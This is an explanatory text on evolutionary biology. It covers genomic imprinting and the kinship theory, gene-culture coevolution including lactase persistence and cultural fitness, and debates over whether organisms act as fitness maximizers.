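Even when both copies of a gene are equally likely to be passed on, the genes in a body can benefit unequally from the offspring of relatives. A half-sibling with the same mother may carry copies of an individual's maternal genes, but is no more likely than an unrelated individual to carry copies of the paternal ones. In mammals, some genes are active or silent depending on which parent they came from. This pattern, called genomic imprinting, allows selection to act on maternal and paternal copies separately.

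### Embryos with two mothers or two fathers

Some lizards and snakes can reproduce without males, but mammals cannot. Biologists had made mouse eggs develop without sperm, but the embryos died. Some suspected the embryos died because sperm supplies something essential besides chromosomes, while others suspected the cause was having two copies of harmful recessive alleles.

In *Completion of mouse embryogenesis requires both the maternal and paternal genomes* (1984), James McGrath and Davor Solter of the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia tested whether chromosomes from mothers and fathers function differently. A newly fertilized egg contains two pronuclei, separate packets of chromosomes, one from the egg and one from the sperm. McGrath and Solter moved pronuclei between fertilized eggs to make embryos with two female pronuclei, embryos with two male pronuclei, and controls with one of each.

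Their later account, *Nucleocytoplasmic interactions in the mouse embryo* (1986), reports that the 348 controls produced 18 pups. At that rate, the 339 embryos with two female pronuclei should have produced about 17 pups, and so should the 328 with two male pronuclei. The first group produced three and the second produced two, and all five turned out to have a parent of each sex because the researchers had misidentified a pronucleus.

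Sheila Barton, Azim Surani and Michael Norris obtained a similar result in Cambridge. According to *Role of paternal and maternal genomes in mouse development* (1984), 40 to 50 per cent of their eggs with one male and one female pronucleus developed to term, but none with two male pronuclei did. Embryos with two mothers could form a recognizable body but very little of the tissue that becomes the placenta. Embryos with two fathers formed that tissue fairly well, but their bodies were stunted.

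The two sets of chromosomes differ in their chemical marks, mainly methyl groups, which are small clusters of atoms attached to the DNA. Eggs and sperm have these marks in different places. An embryo loses most of them soon after fertilization, but some control regions keep theirs because a protein called ZFP57 binds to them and attracts the enzymes that maintain the marks. The control regions determine which parent's copy of the nearby genes is active. Cells that will become an animal's eggs or sperm erase the old marks and add new ones according to the animal's sex. Every copy a man passes on therefore has paternal marks, including those he inherited from his mother.

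Jirtle (2025), in *Epigenetics, human imprintome, and chronic diseases*, counts about 143 genes that experiments have shown to be imprinted in mice, 120 in humans and 23 in marsupials. The human total may grow, since Jirtle's group has identified 1,488 candidate control regions. But Ferguson-Smith and Bourc'his (2018), in *The discovery and importance of genomic imprinting*, thought researchers had probably already found all the control regions that keep their marks for life and in every tissue, about 25 of them.

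### The kinship theory

Silencing one copy of a gene is risky because the body has no working spare if the active copy is defective. Moore and Haig (1991), in *Genomic imprinting in mammalian development*, proposed that imprinting evolved because of a conflict between maternal and paternal genes over the nutrients a mother gives her offspring. Biologists now call this the kinship theory. It applies Hamilton's rule to each of the two copies separately.

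Suppose a fetus can take extra food that benefits it by B and harms its mother's later offspring by C. Each later sibling has a 0.2 chance of having the same father. It therefore has a 1/2 chance of inheriting the same maternal copy of a gene, but only a 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1 chance of inheriting the same paternal copy. An unmarked gene has the same effect whichever parent it came from, so selection on it depends on the average of the two chances, 0.3.

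Suppose also that the food comes in portions, each of which lowers the later offspring's survival by a total of 10 percentage points. The first portion raises the fetus's survival by 8 points, and the next four raise it by 6, 4, 2 and 0.5. The table shows how many portions selection favours taking.

| Gene copy in the fetus | Selection favours taking food if | Best number of portions |
|---|---|---|
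| Maternal | B > 0.5C | 2 |
| Unmarked | B > 0.3C | 3 |
| Paternal | B > 0.1C | 4 |

The genes in one fetus thus have three different optima, although the fetus can take only one amount of food. Genes active in the mother's body have a fourth. Each is equally likely to be in any of her children, so selection favours giving the food only if B exceeds C, which here means giving no extra portions. Maternal copies in the fetus are therefore not selected simply to do what is best for the mother. If all her children had the same father, the maternal and paternal copies would both have a threshold of 0.5C, and the conflict between them would disappear.

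The theory also explains why one copy goes silent. Suppose a gene promotes growth, and the best total output is 120 units for the paternal copy and 80 for the maternal one. Each copy starts at 50. Selection raises the paternal copy's output to 70, which makes the total 120, and then lowers the maternal copy's to 10, which makes it 80. The paternal copy's output then rises to 110, the maternal copy's falls to zero and can go no lower, and the paternal copy's settles at 120. By the same reasoning, the paternal copy should go silent if a gene restricts growth. Biologists call this rule "the loudest voice prevails".

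### Growth genes and human disorders

The mouse genes *Igf2* and *Igf2r* fit these predictions well. *Igf2* produces a protein that promotes growth, and only the father's copy is active. *Igf2r* produces a receptor that helps break down that protein, and only the mother's copy is active. The match is weaker in humans. Jirtle notes that both copies of the human *IGF2R* are active in every tissue examined, apart from occasional silencing in the placenta.

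Two human growth disorders can result from opposite errors at one control region near *IGF2*. In Beckwith–Wiedemann syndrome, extra methyl marks can leave both copies of *IGF2* active, so the fetus grows too large. In 40 to 65 per cent of people with Silver–Russell syndrome, the region has too few marks, so *IGF2* is less active and they grow poorly.

Prader–Willi and Angelman syndromes both involve the same part of chromosome 15. Keverne (1996) describes children with Prader–Willi syndrome who inherited both copies of this region from their mothers. They overeat, become obese and have impaired sexual function. Children with Angelman syndrome lack part of the maternal copy or have two paternal ones. They have intellectual disabilities, jerky movements and seizures.

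These syndromes are harder to interpret than the growth disorders. Babies with Prader–Willi syndrome suck weakly, as the kinship theory would predict if the missing paternal genes normally increase a baby's demands on its mother. But they later overeat, which seems to be the opposite of what the theory predicts. Explaining this requires a further assumption, for example that an older child who eats other food takes less milk.

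### Mice with two fathers

In 2018 Wei Li's team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences produced mice from two males by editing seven imprinted regions, but the pups died soon after birth. According to Khedkar's *In a First, Mouse Pups with Two Dads Live to Adulthood*, their overgrown organs had compressed their chests. In January 2025 the team announced that it had modified 20 regions. Nearly 12 per cent of the embryos survived to birth, up from 1.2 per cent, and some of the pups reached adulthood. These adults were large, short-lived and sterile.

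A second team changed the marks at seven control regions. Only three viable pups came from 259 embryos, according to the Progress Educational Trust, but two of the pups grew up and were fertile.

These experiments confirm that imprinting is the main reason mammals need a parent of each sex. They also support the kinship theory, because mice with two fathers tend to be larger than normal and mice with two mothers tend to be smaller, as Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Engineered bipaternal mice reveal the consequences of life without a maternal genomic contribution*.

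The deaths of the unedited embryos are weaker evidence for the theory, because the embryos may have died simply from having the wrong number of active gene copies. *Balanced gene dosage control rather than parental origin underpins genomic imprinting* describes mice in which researchers swapped the roles of the two parents' copies at one cluster of genes. All seven pups with the swap survived, although littermates with only half of the change died. *Generation of live mice from haploid ESCs with germline-DMR deletions or switch* reports that edits to control regions still worked when researchers exchanged them between the maternal and paternal genomes. Mice have evidently come to depend on having one active copy of these genes, but this doesn't explain why selection silenced the other one.

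### Rival explanations

Jason Wolf and Reinmar Hager's coadaptation theory treats imprinting as a way to choose between alleles. A pup may do better if its traits match its mother's, for instance if the way it begs for food suits the way she responds. The pup's maternal copy of a gene is certain to be one she also carries, so silencing the paternal copy makes a match more likely.

Troy Day and Russell Bonduriansky instead proposed that imprinting results from sexually antagonistic alleles. A father has already succeeded as a male, so his copy of a gene is more likely than the mother's to suit males. *Evolution of Genomic Imprinting with Biparental Care* explains that silencing the maternal copy can then spread if the gain through sons exceeds the loss through daughters.

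Several observations could help to distinguish the theories:

| Theory | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Kinship | Imprinted genes affect relatives who are more closely related through one parent, and the conflict disappears under lifelong monogamy |
| Coadaptation | Offspring do better when the active copy matches their mother's traits |
| Sexual antagonism | Imprinted genes have alleles that help one sex and harm the other |

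The coadaptation and sexual antagonism theories also usually require a population to keep more than one allele of the gene, since otherwise it makes no difference which copy is active. The kinship theory does not require this, because it concerns how active a gene is, and identical copies can still have different best levels of activity.

Biologists have found imprinting in placental mammals, marsupials and the food-storing tissue of seeds, but not in the genes they have tested in birds and egg-laying mammals. The kinship theory predicts this pattern, since a father's genes in an egg-laying species have little chance to influence how much the mother puts into the egg. But the pattern doesn't settle the matter, because matching between mother and offspring may also be more important during pregnancy and suckling. Insects offer a more independent test. Marshall, van Zweden and colleagues (2020),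 in *Parent of origin gene expression in the bumblebee, Bombus terrestris*, concluded that their results support the kinship theory, as had an earlier study of honeybees.

The most direct dispute concerns *Grb10*, a gene that restricts growth and is imprinted in both mouse pups and their mothers' mammary tissue. Michael Cowley and colleagues argued that their data supported coadaptation and contradicted the kinship theory, because a conflict between mother and father could not explain imprinting in the mother's own tissue. *Mother and Offspring in Conflict* replies that the conflict is between genes from different parents, and a mother's mammary tissue contains genes from both of her own parents. On this account, the kinship theory explains imprinting in both places, and coadaptation explains it only in pups. The reply is right about where the conflict lies, but its explanation of the pups'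 weights depends on a substantial assumption, that the mice were more closely related through their fathers.

The kinship theory has the best support overall, largely because the other theories offer no general explanation for why paternal copies promote growth and maternal copies restrict it. But it still doesn't convincingly explain many imprinted genes, and different genes may have become imprinted for different reasons.

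### Brinkmanship between genes

The loudest-voice rule predicts the outcome at a single gene, but most traits depend on many genes. Selection can raise the output of a growth-promoting gene that is active only when inherited from the father, then the output of a growth-restricting gene that is active only when inherited from the mother, and so on. Kennedy and Higginson (2025), in *Brinkmanship in intragenomic conflict*, modelled how this escalation stops. They assumed the escalation endangers the whole body, for example because higher gene activity disrupts other traits or makes development more erratic.

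In their model, a fetus gets a share y of some food and a later sibling gets the rest. Paternal and maternal genes each put some effort into shifting y, and k is the average of the two efforts. The fitnesses are

fetus: α + 1 − (1 − y)² − λk²

sibling: α + 1 − y² + qλk²

where α is a baseline, λ measures how dangerous escalation is, and q is the fraction of the fetus's loss that the sibling recovers as extra resources. If siblings never share a father, the best share for the fetus is 1 for its paternal genes and 2/3 for its maternal genes. With no effort on either side, it gets the midpoint, 5/6, or about 83 per cent.

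When both sides act at once, the fetus ends up with 80 per cent if q is 0 and 75 per cent if q is 1, which is closer to the maternal optimum. Maternal genes have more to gain because they can benefit through both siblings, and the fetus's sibling needs food more. They also have less to lose when q is above 0, because harm to the fetus frees resources for a sibling that may carry copies of those genes.

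The degree of danger affects only how far the escalation goes, not how the food is divided. With q at 0, the harm to the fetus, λk², is 0.044 when λ is 0.1 and 0.015 when λ is 0.3, on a scale where all the food is worth 1. Tripling the danger cuts the harm to about a third because both sides stop much sooner. When λ is 0.1, both sets of genes do worse than if neither had made any effort. When λ is 0.3, the paternal genes still do worse, but the maternal genes roughly break even because their larger share of the outcome makes up for the harm.

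The order in which genes act during development can change which side wins. If paternal genes act first and q is 0, they do better than when both act at once if λ exceeds 1/6, and they get more than half of what is in dispute if λ exceeds 1/4. By escalating early, they use up most of the risk worth taking, so selection favours restraint in the maternal genes that act later.

Kennedy and Higginson suggest that some miscarriages and developmental disorders could be by-products of this process. The idea is plausible but untested. Nobody has measured how risk rises with escalation in a real conflict of this kind. The results for genes that act in sequence also assume that later genes can respond to what earlier ones did in the same body.

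### More than one inclusive fitness

Biologists usually calculate an individual's inclusive fitness from its average relatedness to each relative, which in the example is 0.3. Haig (2007), in *Genomic imprinting and social behavior*, points out that they are implicitly assuming that a gene's maternal and paternal copies have the same effects. The assumption is reasonable for most genes, because even if the known number of imprinted genes in humans doubled, they would be only about 1 per cent of the total. Inclusive fitness in its usual form is therefore a fair description of what selection favours in most of the genome.

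But the exceptions may affect behaviour disproportionately, since about half of known imprinted genes are imprinted in the brain. Conflicts between maternal and paternal copies can also continue into adulthood. Faria, Varela and Gardner (2017), in *Sexual selection modulates genetic conflicts and patterns of genomic imprinting*, modelled males that gain matings by harming females. If males move away from home more than females do, neighbours tend to be more closely related through their mothers, and selection on a male's maternal genes favours less harm than selection on his paternal genes does. If females move more, the reverse is true. They found no such conflict over how strongly females resist, because resistance that increases a female's number of offspring also benefits the relatives who mate with her.

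## Culture as a second inheritance system, from the 1980s

People acquire languages, skills and customs, which can pass between unrelated people. Dual inheritance theory treats culture as a second inheritance system alongside the genetic one. If the theory is right, a custom can spread even though its followers have fewer children, and selection on genes only partly explains human behavior.

### Learning from parents, other adults and peers

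The Stanford geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman published the first mathematical models of cultural inheritance in 1973. *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024), which Feldman co-wrote, traces the models to public claims at the time that genes determine intelligence. Family members may be alike because they learn from one another, and the models showed that this seriously affects estimates of how heritable a trait is.

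In a 1981 book, Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman worked out what happens when culture is passed on in different ways. It can pass from parents to children (vertical transmission), from other adults to children (oblique) or between people of the same generation (horizontal). *Cultural Evolution*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, notes that human genes pass only vertically. Researchers have to measure how much culture does the same through fieldwork. In 1986 Barry Hewlett and Cavalli-Sforza studied how the Aka, foragers in the Central African Republic, learn practical skills, and concluded that parents were extremely important.

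The simplest of these models predicts that a trait will eventually disappear if parents pass it on less reliably than its rival. *Cultural Transmission* (2020) points out that this doesn't fit the resilience of many cultural minorities. In 1985 the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson added more psychology to the models. In their versions, people may alter what they learn before passing it on. They also copy selectively, and may prefer whatever is most common (conformity) or prefer to copy people with high status (prestige bias).

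Experiments have found both conformist and prestige biases. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, participants copy the majority disproportionately, but less than would maximize their payoff. They copy prestigious people only when prestige is a reliable sign of success and they can't observe success directly.

### A custom that costs its followers children

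Suppose a custom reduces its followers' offspring to 0.9 of the norm. All their children adopt it, and each follower also converts 0.2 other people per generation. While the custom is rare, the number of followers multiplies each generation by

0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1

The custom becomes nearly seven times as common in 20 generations, although its followers have 10 per cent fewer children than their neighbours throughout. In general, a custom spreads from rarity if

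w × v + h > 1

where w is its followers' offspring relative to the norm, v is the fraction of those offspring who adopt it, and h is the number of other people each follower converts. If only 80 per cent of the children adopted this custom, the total would be 0.92 and it would die out. At the other extreme, a religious order whose members have no children can grow only if each of them recruits more than one successor. Customs that favour small families could spread by conversion too, though what falling birth rates reveal about human goals is a separate question.

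If conversions fall in proportion to the number of potential converts left, the custom in the example spreads to the whole population, and everyone then has 10 per cent fewer children than before. While it spreads, the selection term in the Price equation is negative and the transmission term is positive and larger, as they are for a driving gene that gets into more than half of a carrier's sperm.

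As with the driver, selection should favour resistance. Suppose an allele makes people immune to the custom. Once nearly everyone else follows it, people with the allele have about 11 per cent more children than others (1 for every 0.9). If we ignore the pairing of genes, the allele needs about 87 generations, or more than 2,000 years, to rise from one copy in 10,000 to half the population. El Mouden, André and colleagues used the Price equation in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour* to show that genes and culture will evolve against each other whenever genetic and cultural fitness are not perfectly aligned. But customs can change a great deal in 2,000 years, so people may give up the custom long before the allele becomes common.

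### Milk, famine and lactase persistence

Culture can also change which alleles help people have children. Feldman and Laland (1996), in *Gene-culture coevolutionary theory*, give the example of the sickle-cell allele. Some West African populations cut down trees to grow yams, and rain then collects in pools where mosquitoes breed. The increase in malaria strengthens selection for the allele, so its frequency depends partly on how people farm.

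Their main example is milk. All infants make lactase, an enzyme that breaks down the milk sugar lactose, but most people stop making much of it in childhood. Others have an allele that keeps production going, a trait biologists call lactase persistence. In some populations with a history of dairy farming, more than 90 per cent of people can absorb lactose, compared with typically less than 20 per cent in populations without one.

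Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza modelled the allele and the habit of drinking milk together. They found that the allele's success depended critically on how likely milk drinkers' children were to drink milk themselves. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the allele raises the number of offspring by 5 per cent, but only in milk drinkers, and starts at a frequency of one in a thousand. If 90 per cent of people drink milk, the average advantage is 4.5 per cent, and nearly everyone has the allele after 300 generations. If 20 per cent drink it, the advantage is 1 per cent, and the allele reaches a frequency of only about 2 per cent in the same time.

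The allele therefore seemed to have spread in Europe because people there drank milk. In *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* (2009), Itan, Powell and colleagues considered the allele unlikely to have given any advantage without a supply of fresh milk. In *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022), Richard Evershed and colleagues tested whether greater milk use meant stronger selection. They compiled 6,899 animal fat residues from pottery at 554 sites, dating from 7000 BC to AD 1500, and used the proportion of milk fats to estimate how much milk people used in each place and period. They compared these estimates with published DNA from 1,786 prehistoric people.

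Milk use was already widespread among Europe's first farmers, almost none of whom had the allele that lets adults digest lactose. The earliest known carrier lived around 4700 BC, and the allele did not become common until about 2000 BC. A model in which selection was stronger where people used more milk predicted the DNA data no better than a model with constant selection. Simulations indicated that the method would have detected a link between milk use and selection if one existed.

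Evershed and colleagues also found that, among present-day people in the UK Biobank, about 92 per cent of those without lactase persistence mainly used cow's milk, against 93 per cent of those with it, and the allele for persistence had no meaningful effect on mortality or number of children. So milk seems to do little harm to healthy adults who lack the allele. But diarrhoea can kill someone who is starving or already ill, and Evershed and colleagues proposed that famine and infectious disease made the allele valuable. They had no direct record of either, so they used population swings as a proxy for famine and settlement density as a proxy for infection.

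| What determines the strength of selection in the model | How much more probable the DNA data are than under constant selection |
|---|---|
| Milk use | No more probable |
| Share of wild animals among the bones at a site | 34 times |
| Settlement density | 284 times |
| Population swings | 689 times |

These results are strong evidence against the idea that selection simply followed milk consumption. The evidence for famine and disease is less direct, because both proxies could reflect something else. The amount of sunlight at a site also predicted the data better than constant selection did. This fits an older theory that milk made up for a lack of vitamin D, but many other things vary with latitude, as sunlight does. The study mainly covers Europe. Callaway (2022), in *How Humans’ Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease*, notes that researchers still have to explain why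 dairying is widespread in places such as the Mongolian steppe, where lactose tolerance has never been common.

Culture can determine the direction of selection. Feldman and Laland describe a model they developed with Jochen Kumm, in which parents kill or neglect some of their daughters because they prefer sons. If parents have more children to replace the daughters, selection favours genes for conceiving girls, because women are scarce and some sons never find a mate. If parents do not replace them, selection favours genes for conceiving boys, because parents who start with more sons lose fewer children. The selection can be very strong. A couple with three sons and three daughters who wanted three sons for every daughter would keep four of their six children, giving them a fitness of 0.667 relative to parents with no preference.

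In all these cases, genes still spread because the people who carry them leave more descendants. Culture is part of the environment that determines which genes spread, much as shade from neighbouring plants determines which height is best for a plant. This makes it harder to predict what selection favours, but doesn't give evolution a second objective.

### Whether genes keep culture within limits

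Charles Lumsden and E. O. Wilson argued in 1981 that genes constrain culture, an idea Wilson had earlier described as genes holding culture on a leash. In their theory, selection has shaped the mind to find some customs easier to learn and more appealing than others, so people tend to adopt customs that help spread their genes. Feldman and Laland object to confusing this theory with their own, in which people can adopt a custom regardless of its effect on their fitness.

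In 2025 Nicolas Baumard and Jean-Baptiste André proposed a newer version, in which culture is a form of ecology. In their view, people respond to fashions, tools and institutions as they respond to the weather or the food supply, using minds that genetic selection has shaped. Iritani and West support the idea in *Using inclusive fitness and eco-evolutionary theory to model cultural evolution* and say that inclusive fitness remains "our most general answer to what organisms are selected to maximise".

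But Laurel Fogarty and Sarah Otto argue in *Signatures of selection with cultural interference* that culture differs from every other part of the human environment because it evolves. Unlike the weather, the custom in the earlier example spreads because of its own effect on conversions, and genetic adaptation follows only if a suitable allele arises and has time to spread.

Genetic selection can also favour minds that are open to harmful customs. According to Feldman and Laland, selection favours learning from parents when conditions change too fast for genes to keep up but slowly enough for the parents' knowledge to remain useful. Conformity helps when conditions vary from place to place, because the majority has usually found out what works locally. Selection acts on these general habits of learning, and a habit that helps on average will sometimes lead people to adopt a custom that leaves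 them with fewer children. Genes may therefore constrain culture only loosely, even if Lumsden and Wilson were right that they constrain it.

### Memes and cultural groups

Dawkins suggested in 1976 that ideas, tunes and fashions are replicators in their own right, and called them memes. On this view, a custom persists because it has features that lead people to copy it. *A continuum of mindfulness* (2006) argues that researchers should stop assuming that successful cultural traits improve genetic fitness, or even that people will value them.

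Boyd and Richerson put more weight on competition between groups. Selection between groups needs lasting differences between them, which migration tends to erase. Suppose that 90 per cent of one large group and 10 per cent of another follow a custom, and that a tenth of each group moves to the other every generation. After one round of migration, the shares are 82 and 18 per cent. If every child copies one adult at random, the groups are almost alike after ten generations, at about 54 and 46 per cent.

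If each child now looks at three adults and does what most of them do, the share in the first group rises from 82 per cent back to 91. The groups settle at about 94 and 6 per cent and stay there even as migration continues. Conformity can therefore keep groups culturally distinct while their genes mix. If groups with a certain custom then conquer their neighbours or attract more migrants, the custom can spread even if it harms the individuals who follow it.

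The spread of farming may be an example. Early farmers were less healthy and worse nourished than the people before them, but organized, well-armed farming states took over most of the world. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because farming also supports more people than foraging on the same land. Farmers could have spread partly by having more surviving children, which would be ordinary genetic success, and partly by converting hunter-gatherers to farming.

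### Whether culture is copied at all

The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that culture replicates. People usually see or hear what someone else does and work out their own version, so a tradition can shift towards forms that people find easy to remember or understand. Researchers call this cultural attraction.

Suppose a rhyme has a long and a short version, and people repeat both equally often. One in ten people who hear the long version remembers the short one, while one in a hundred who hear the short version remembers the long one. About 91 per cent of the population will end up with the short version, whichever was more common at the start. Because people repeat both versions equally often, the Price equation's selection term is zero, so transmission accounts for the whole change and there is no cultural fitness to maximize.

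Attraction does not rule out selection, just as mutation does not rule it out in genes. Alberto Acerbi and Alex Mesoudi conclude in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?* that the two approaches differ mainly in focus, and that experiments are needed to find out how faithfully people copy in each case. Tim Lewens is more sceptical about selection. He argues in *Cultural selection* that it isn't needed to explain why cultural traits are well adapted, and emphasizes people's deliberate actions. For example, an engineer can improve a bridge by calculation, without building many versions to see which ones fail.

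### What to count as a copy

Anyone who says that culture maximizes its own fitness has to say how to measure that fitness. *The Trouble with Cultural Evolution*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, objects that memetics has no independent account of why some memes succeed, so calling them fit adds nothing to the fact that they spread. Others made the same complaint about "survival of the fittest".

Ramsey and De Block (2015), in *Is cultural fitness hopelessly confused?*, imagine a designer who draws a T-shirt, scans the drawings and saves copies on a laptop and a flash drive. A factory makes many shirts but sells only 5 per cent of them. Then a film director wears the shirt in interviews, and Belgian arthouse fans buy twenty each. The design's fitness differs depending on whether one counts the drawings, the files, the shirts made, the shirts sold or the people who bought them.

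They count the people who adopt a variant. Photocopying the drawing a hundred times a day doesn't make the design fitter, just as growing more flowers doesn't turn one foxglove into several. They also prefer to measure change over a fixed period, because cultural generations have no clear beginning or end. Counting adopters is sensible, though it works better for a custom that people either follow or don't than for a belief that everyone holds a little differently.

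Even when a cultural variant's success is measured by how many people have it, that number depends on both how readily people adopt it and how long they keep it. Suppose people encounter two unrelated habits once a year, one catchy and one sticky, and no one has either at first. Each year, half of those without the catchy habit adopt it, and half of those with it drop it. For the sticky habit, the figures are 20 per cent and 5 per cent. After one year, 50 per cent of people have the catchy habit and 20 per cent have the sticky one. By the fourth year, the sticky habit is more common, and it eventually reaches 80 per cent.

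In 2009 Pontus Strimling, Magnus Enquist and Kimmo Eriksson found a deeper problem with cultural fitness, using a model with three cultural variants. The first could coexist with either of the others, which suggested that all three were equally fit, but the third beat the second. They concluded that if people have few opportunities to learn, cultural fitness may be meaningless. Ramsey and De Block reply that the same thing could happen among trees. In a forest with occasional fires and landslides, Douglas fir can coexist with either hemlock or spruce, but this doesn't tell us whether hemlock or spruce would win without the fir.

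The reply shows only that biology has the same difficulty as culture. When each of two types can invade the other, no single score predicts the outcome, so a cultural fitness that holds only for a particular set of competitors is not a fixed objective. Even where the measure works, it gives each custom a separate score. Two rival religions both spread by winning followers, but one gains at the other's expense, much as the driver and its suppressor do. If culture adds any objectives, it therefore seems to add many competing ones.

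Daniel Nettle doubts that one Darwinian theory can cover all this. He writes in *Hanging On To The Edges* (2017) that after some forty years of conceptual discussion, social science journals are still not full of calculations of cultural fitness.

### Whether culture is overtaking genes

In 2025 Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood argued in *BioScience* that culture is replacing genes as the main force in human evolution, a theory described in the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*. They also expect selection to act increasingly on groups, which could in time become something like single organisms.

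An earlier version of the paper, by Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, compares the two systems with an equation that animal breeders use:

change in a trait per unit of time = h² × S / G

Here h² is the fraction of the trait's variation that is inherited, S measures how strongly selection favours some values over others, and G is the time between generations. For culture, G is the time between learning something and passing it on, which can be seconds. If G is 25 years for genes and one year for culture, and h² and S are the same for both, culture changes a trait 25 times as fast.

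They propose two indices to track the transition. The first divides the variation in a trait that culture explains by the variation that culture and genes explain together. If culture explains 30 per cent and genes explain 10 per cent, the index is 0.75. The second is the proportion of the variation in people's fitness that is between groups rather than within them.

Both indices could mislead. The first would be close to 1 for a person's native language, because genes explain almost none of the differences in which language people speak, although nobody could learn a language without the genes that build a human brain. The second can be high even when groups have no effect on anyone. It is 0.36 in the earlier example of two groups in which some members have 3 offspring and the rest have 2, regardless of what anyone else does.

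Biologists had already questioned whether humans are becoming part of a larger unit. Eörs Szathmáry thought human groups were too short-lived for such a transition in a purely biological sense, and Stephen Stearns suggested that migration and trade may have stalled it. Waring and Wood answer in *BioScience* that cultural groups can stay distinct while genes mix, and the example of conformity supports this. *Did Down‐Regulated Instincts Enable Human Gene‐Culture Coevolution?* also predicts a continuing shift from genetic to cultural evolution, on the grounds that learned behaviour has made instincts less important.

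The claim that culture evolves faster than genes is plausible, but it doesn't show that culture solves people's problems better. When the breeder's equation describes culture, the selection differential, S, depends on whom people choose to copy, and they may copy something harmful. If a custom that left its followers with a tenth fewer children spread quickly enough, that would count as fast cultural evolution.

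## Whether organisms act as if maximizing fitness, from 1996

Selection could lack a single objective and still produce organisms that behave as if they had one. Behavioural ecologists, who study how animals' behaviour affects their survival and reproduction, routinely assume that selection produces such organisms. Birch quotes a 2012 textbook in which Davies, Krebs and West write that individuals "should be designed by natural selection to maximize their fitness".

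Biologists can treat animals as if they maximize fitness without assuming that the animals plan. A researcher lists the options open to an animal, works out which would give it the highest fitness, and checks whether the animal takes it. Economists study firms and shoppers in much the same way. The method is convenient because biologists rarely know which genes affect a behaviour. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, call the bet that the genetic details won't matter the "phenotypic gambit" and consider it remarkably successful.

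Wild and West list sex allocation, the virulence of parasites and signalling between parents and offspring among the topics on which this approach has produced testable predictions. Sex allocation is a good example. Some tiny wasps lay their eggs in the pupa of a fly, and the young mate with one another before the daughters leave. Suppose two females each lay 20 eggs in the same pupa, and count a mother's success as her daughters plus the females that her sons fertilize. If each lays 10 sons and 10 daughters, each scores 20. A female that switched to 5 sons and 15 daughters would score 23.3, because her sons would still fertilize a third of the 25 females. Once both lay 5 sons, each scores 30 and neither can gain by changing. A female alone on a pupa needs only enough sons to fertilize her daughters. Hamilton published this theory in 1967, and *Nasonia* wasps do lay mostly daughters when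 alone and a larger share of sons when they share a host. (The calculation leaves out a small correction for inbreeding.)

Such successes support the models of particular traits more than the general principle. Levin and Grafen acknowledge that field biologists use maximization as a working hypothesis and can seldom test whether fitness is at its maximum, because they usually lack the genetic information to do so.

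### Sickle cells and the streetcar

The sickle-cell allele is a counterexample. Suppose again that people with no copy of the allele have a fitness of 0.9, people with one copy 1 and people with two copies 0.1. If the allele starts at 50 per cent, half of all newborns have one copy, which is the best phenotype, and mean fitness is 0.75. One generation of selection cuts the allele's frequency to 37 per cent, and 46 per cent of the next newborns have one copy. The allele settles at 10 per cent, when 18 per cent of newborns have one copy. Mean fitness has risen to 0.91, but selection has made the best phenotype much rarer. This is the opposite of what MAX-D, the claim about the direction of change in individuals, would lead us to expect.

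In 1996 the theoretical biologist Peter Hammerstein proposed that such obstacles are temporary. In a passage Birch quotes, he compared an evolving population to a streetcar. Genetic details largely determine its temporary stops, but selection on the phenotype mainly determines its final one. The sickle-cell equilibrium would be a temporary stop. If a mutation produced a new allele that protected every carrier against malaria and never caused anaemia, its carriers would have a fitness of 1 in a population that averages 0.91. While rare, the allele would become about 10 per cent more common each generation, and a hundred times as common in 49 generations. It would spread until nearly everyone had the best phenotype.

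Hammerstein argued that the final stop is a Nash equilibrium, in which each organism does as well as it can given what the others are doing. The 2-metre plants in the earlier example are at such an equilibrium, even though each leaves fewer seeds than the shrubs they replaced.

A population needs suitable mutations and enough time to reach the final stop. Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, who obtained related results, added that selection on the trait must stay the same while the population moves slowly from one genetic equilibrium to the next. If malaria disappeared before the new allele arose, people with no sickle-cell allele would be as fit as people with one copy, and the population would head for a different stop. Eshel and Feldman expected populations in a newly colonized habitat to be near only a short-term equilibrium. Birch concludes that the streetcar theory supports individual maximization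 only where these conditions held, and mathematics alone cannot establish that they did. This seems a serious restriction for humans, whose surroundings and customs have changed repeatedly.

### Formal Darwinism

Alan Grafen, a biologist at Oxford, has tried to justify more directly the idea that individuals act as if maximizing fitness. His "Formal Darwinism" project connects the Price equation to what economists call an optimization programme, which consists of a set of available phenotypes and a quantity to be maximized, the maximand. The solution is whichever phenotype gives the maximand its highest value. In Grafen's first version, from 2002, the maximand is an individual's expected number of offspring relative to the population average.

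Grafen needed two further ideas to connect them. There is *scope for selection* if the average of some inherited quantity would change in the next generation. The quantity can be the frequency of a real allele, but it can also be hypothetical, as long as offspring would inherit it by averaging their parents' contributions. There is *potential for positive selection* if selection would favour some available phenotype were it present. Grafen then proved four links:

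- If every individual has the best available phenotype, there is neither scope for selection nor potential for positive selection.
- If all individuals fall equally short of the best, there is no scope for selection, but there is potential for positive selection.
- If individuals differ in the maximand, there is scope for selection, and each allele's frequency changes by its covariance with the maximand.
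- If there is neither scope nor potential, every individual has the best available phenotype.

The proofs assume fair inheritance and no mutation. They also assume that all individuals face the same problem, so two organisms that swapped phenotypes would swap fitnesses. The 2002 version also excludes social behaviour and frequency dependence.

Birch objects that the links don't prove that evolution comes to rest when organisms are optimal, though they appear to. A population can be at rest while there is scope for selection, and it can change when there is neither scope nor potential. At the sickle-cell equilibrium, allele frequencies have stopped changing, yet people still differ in fitness. There is scope for selection because a hypothetical gene could track those differences, even though neither real allele does. If everyone has one copy of the sickle-cell allele, everyone has the best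 phenotype and the same fitness, so there is neither scope nor potential. But half of the next generation lack that phenotype, and selection then starts to remove the sickle-cell allele. The streetcar theory can't solve this problem, because it relies on new mutations and the links assume that none arise.

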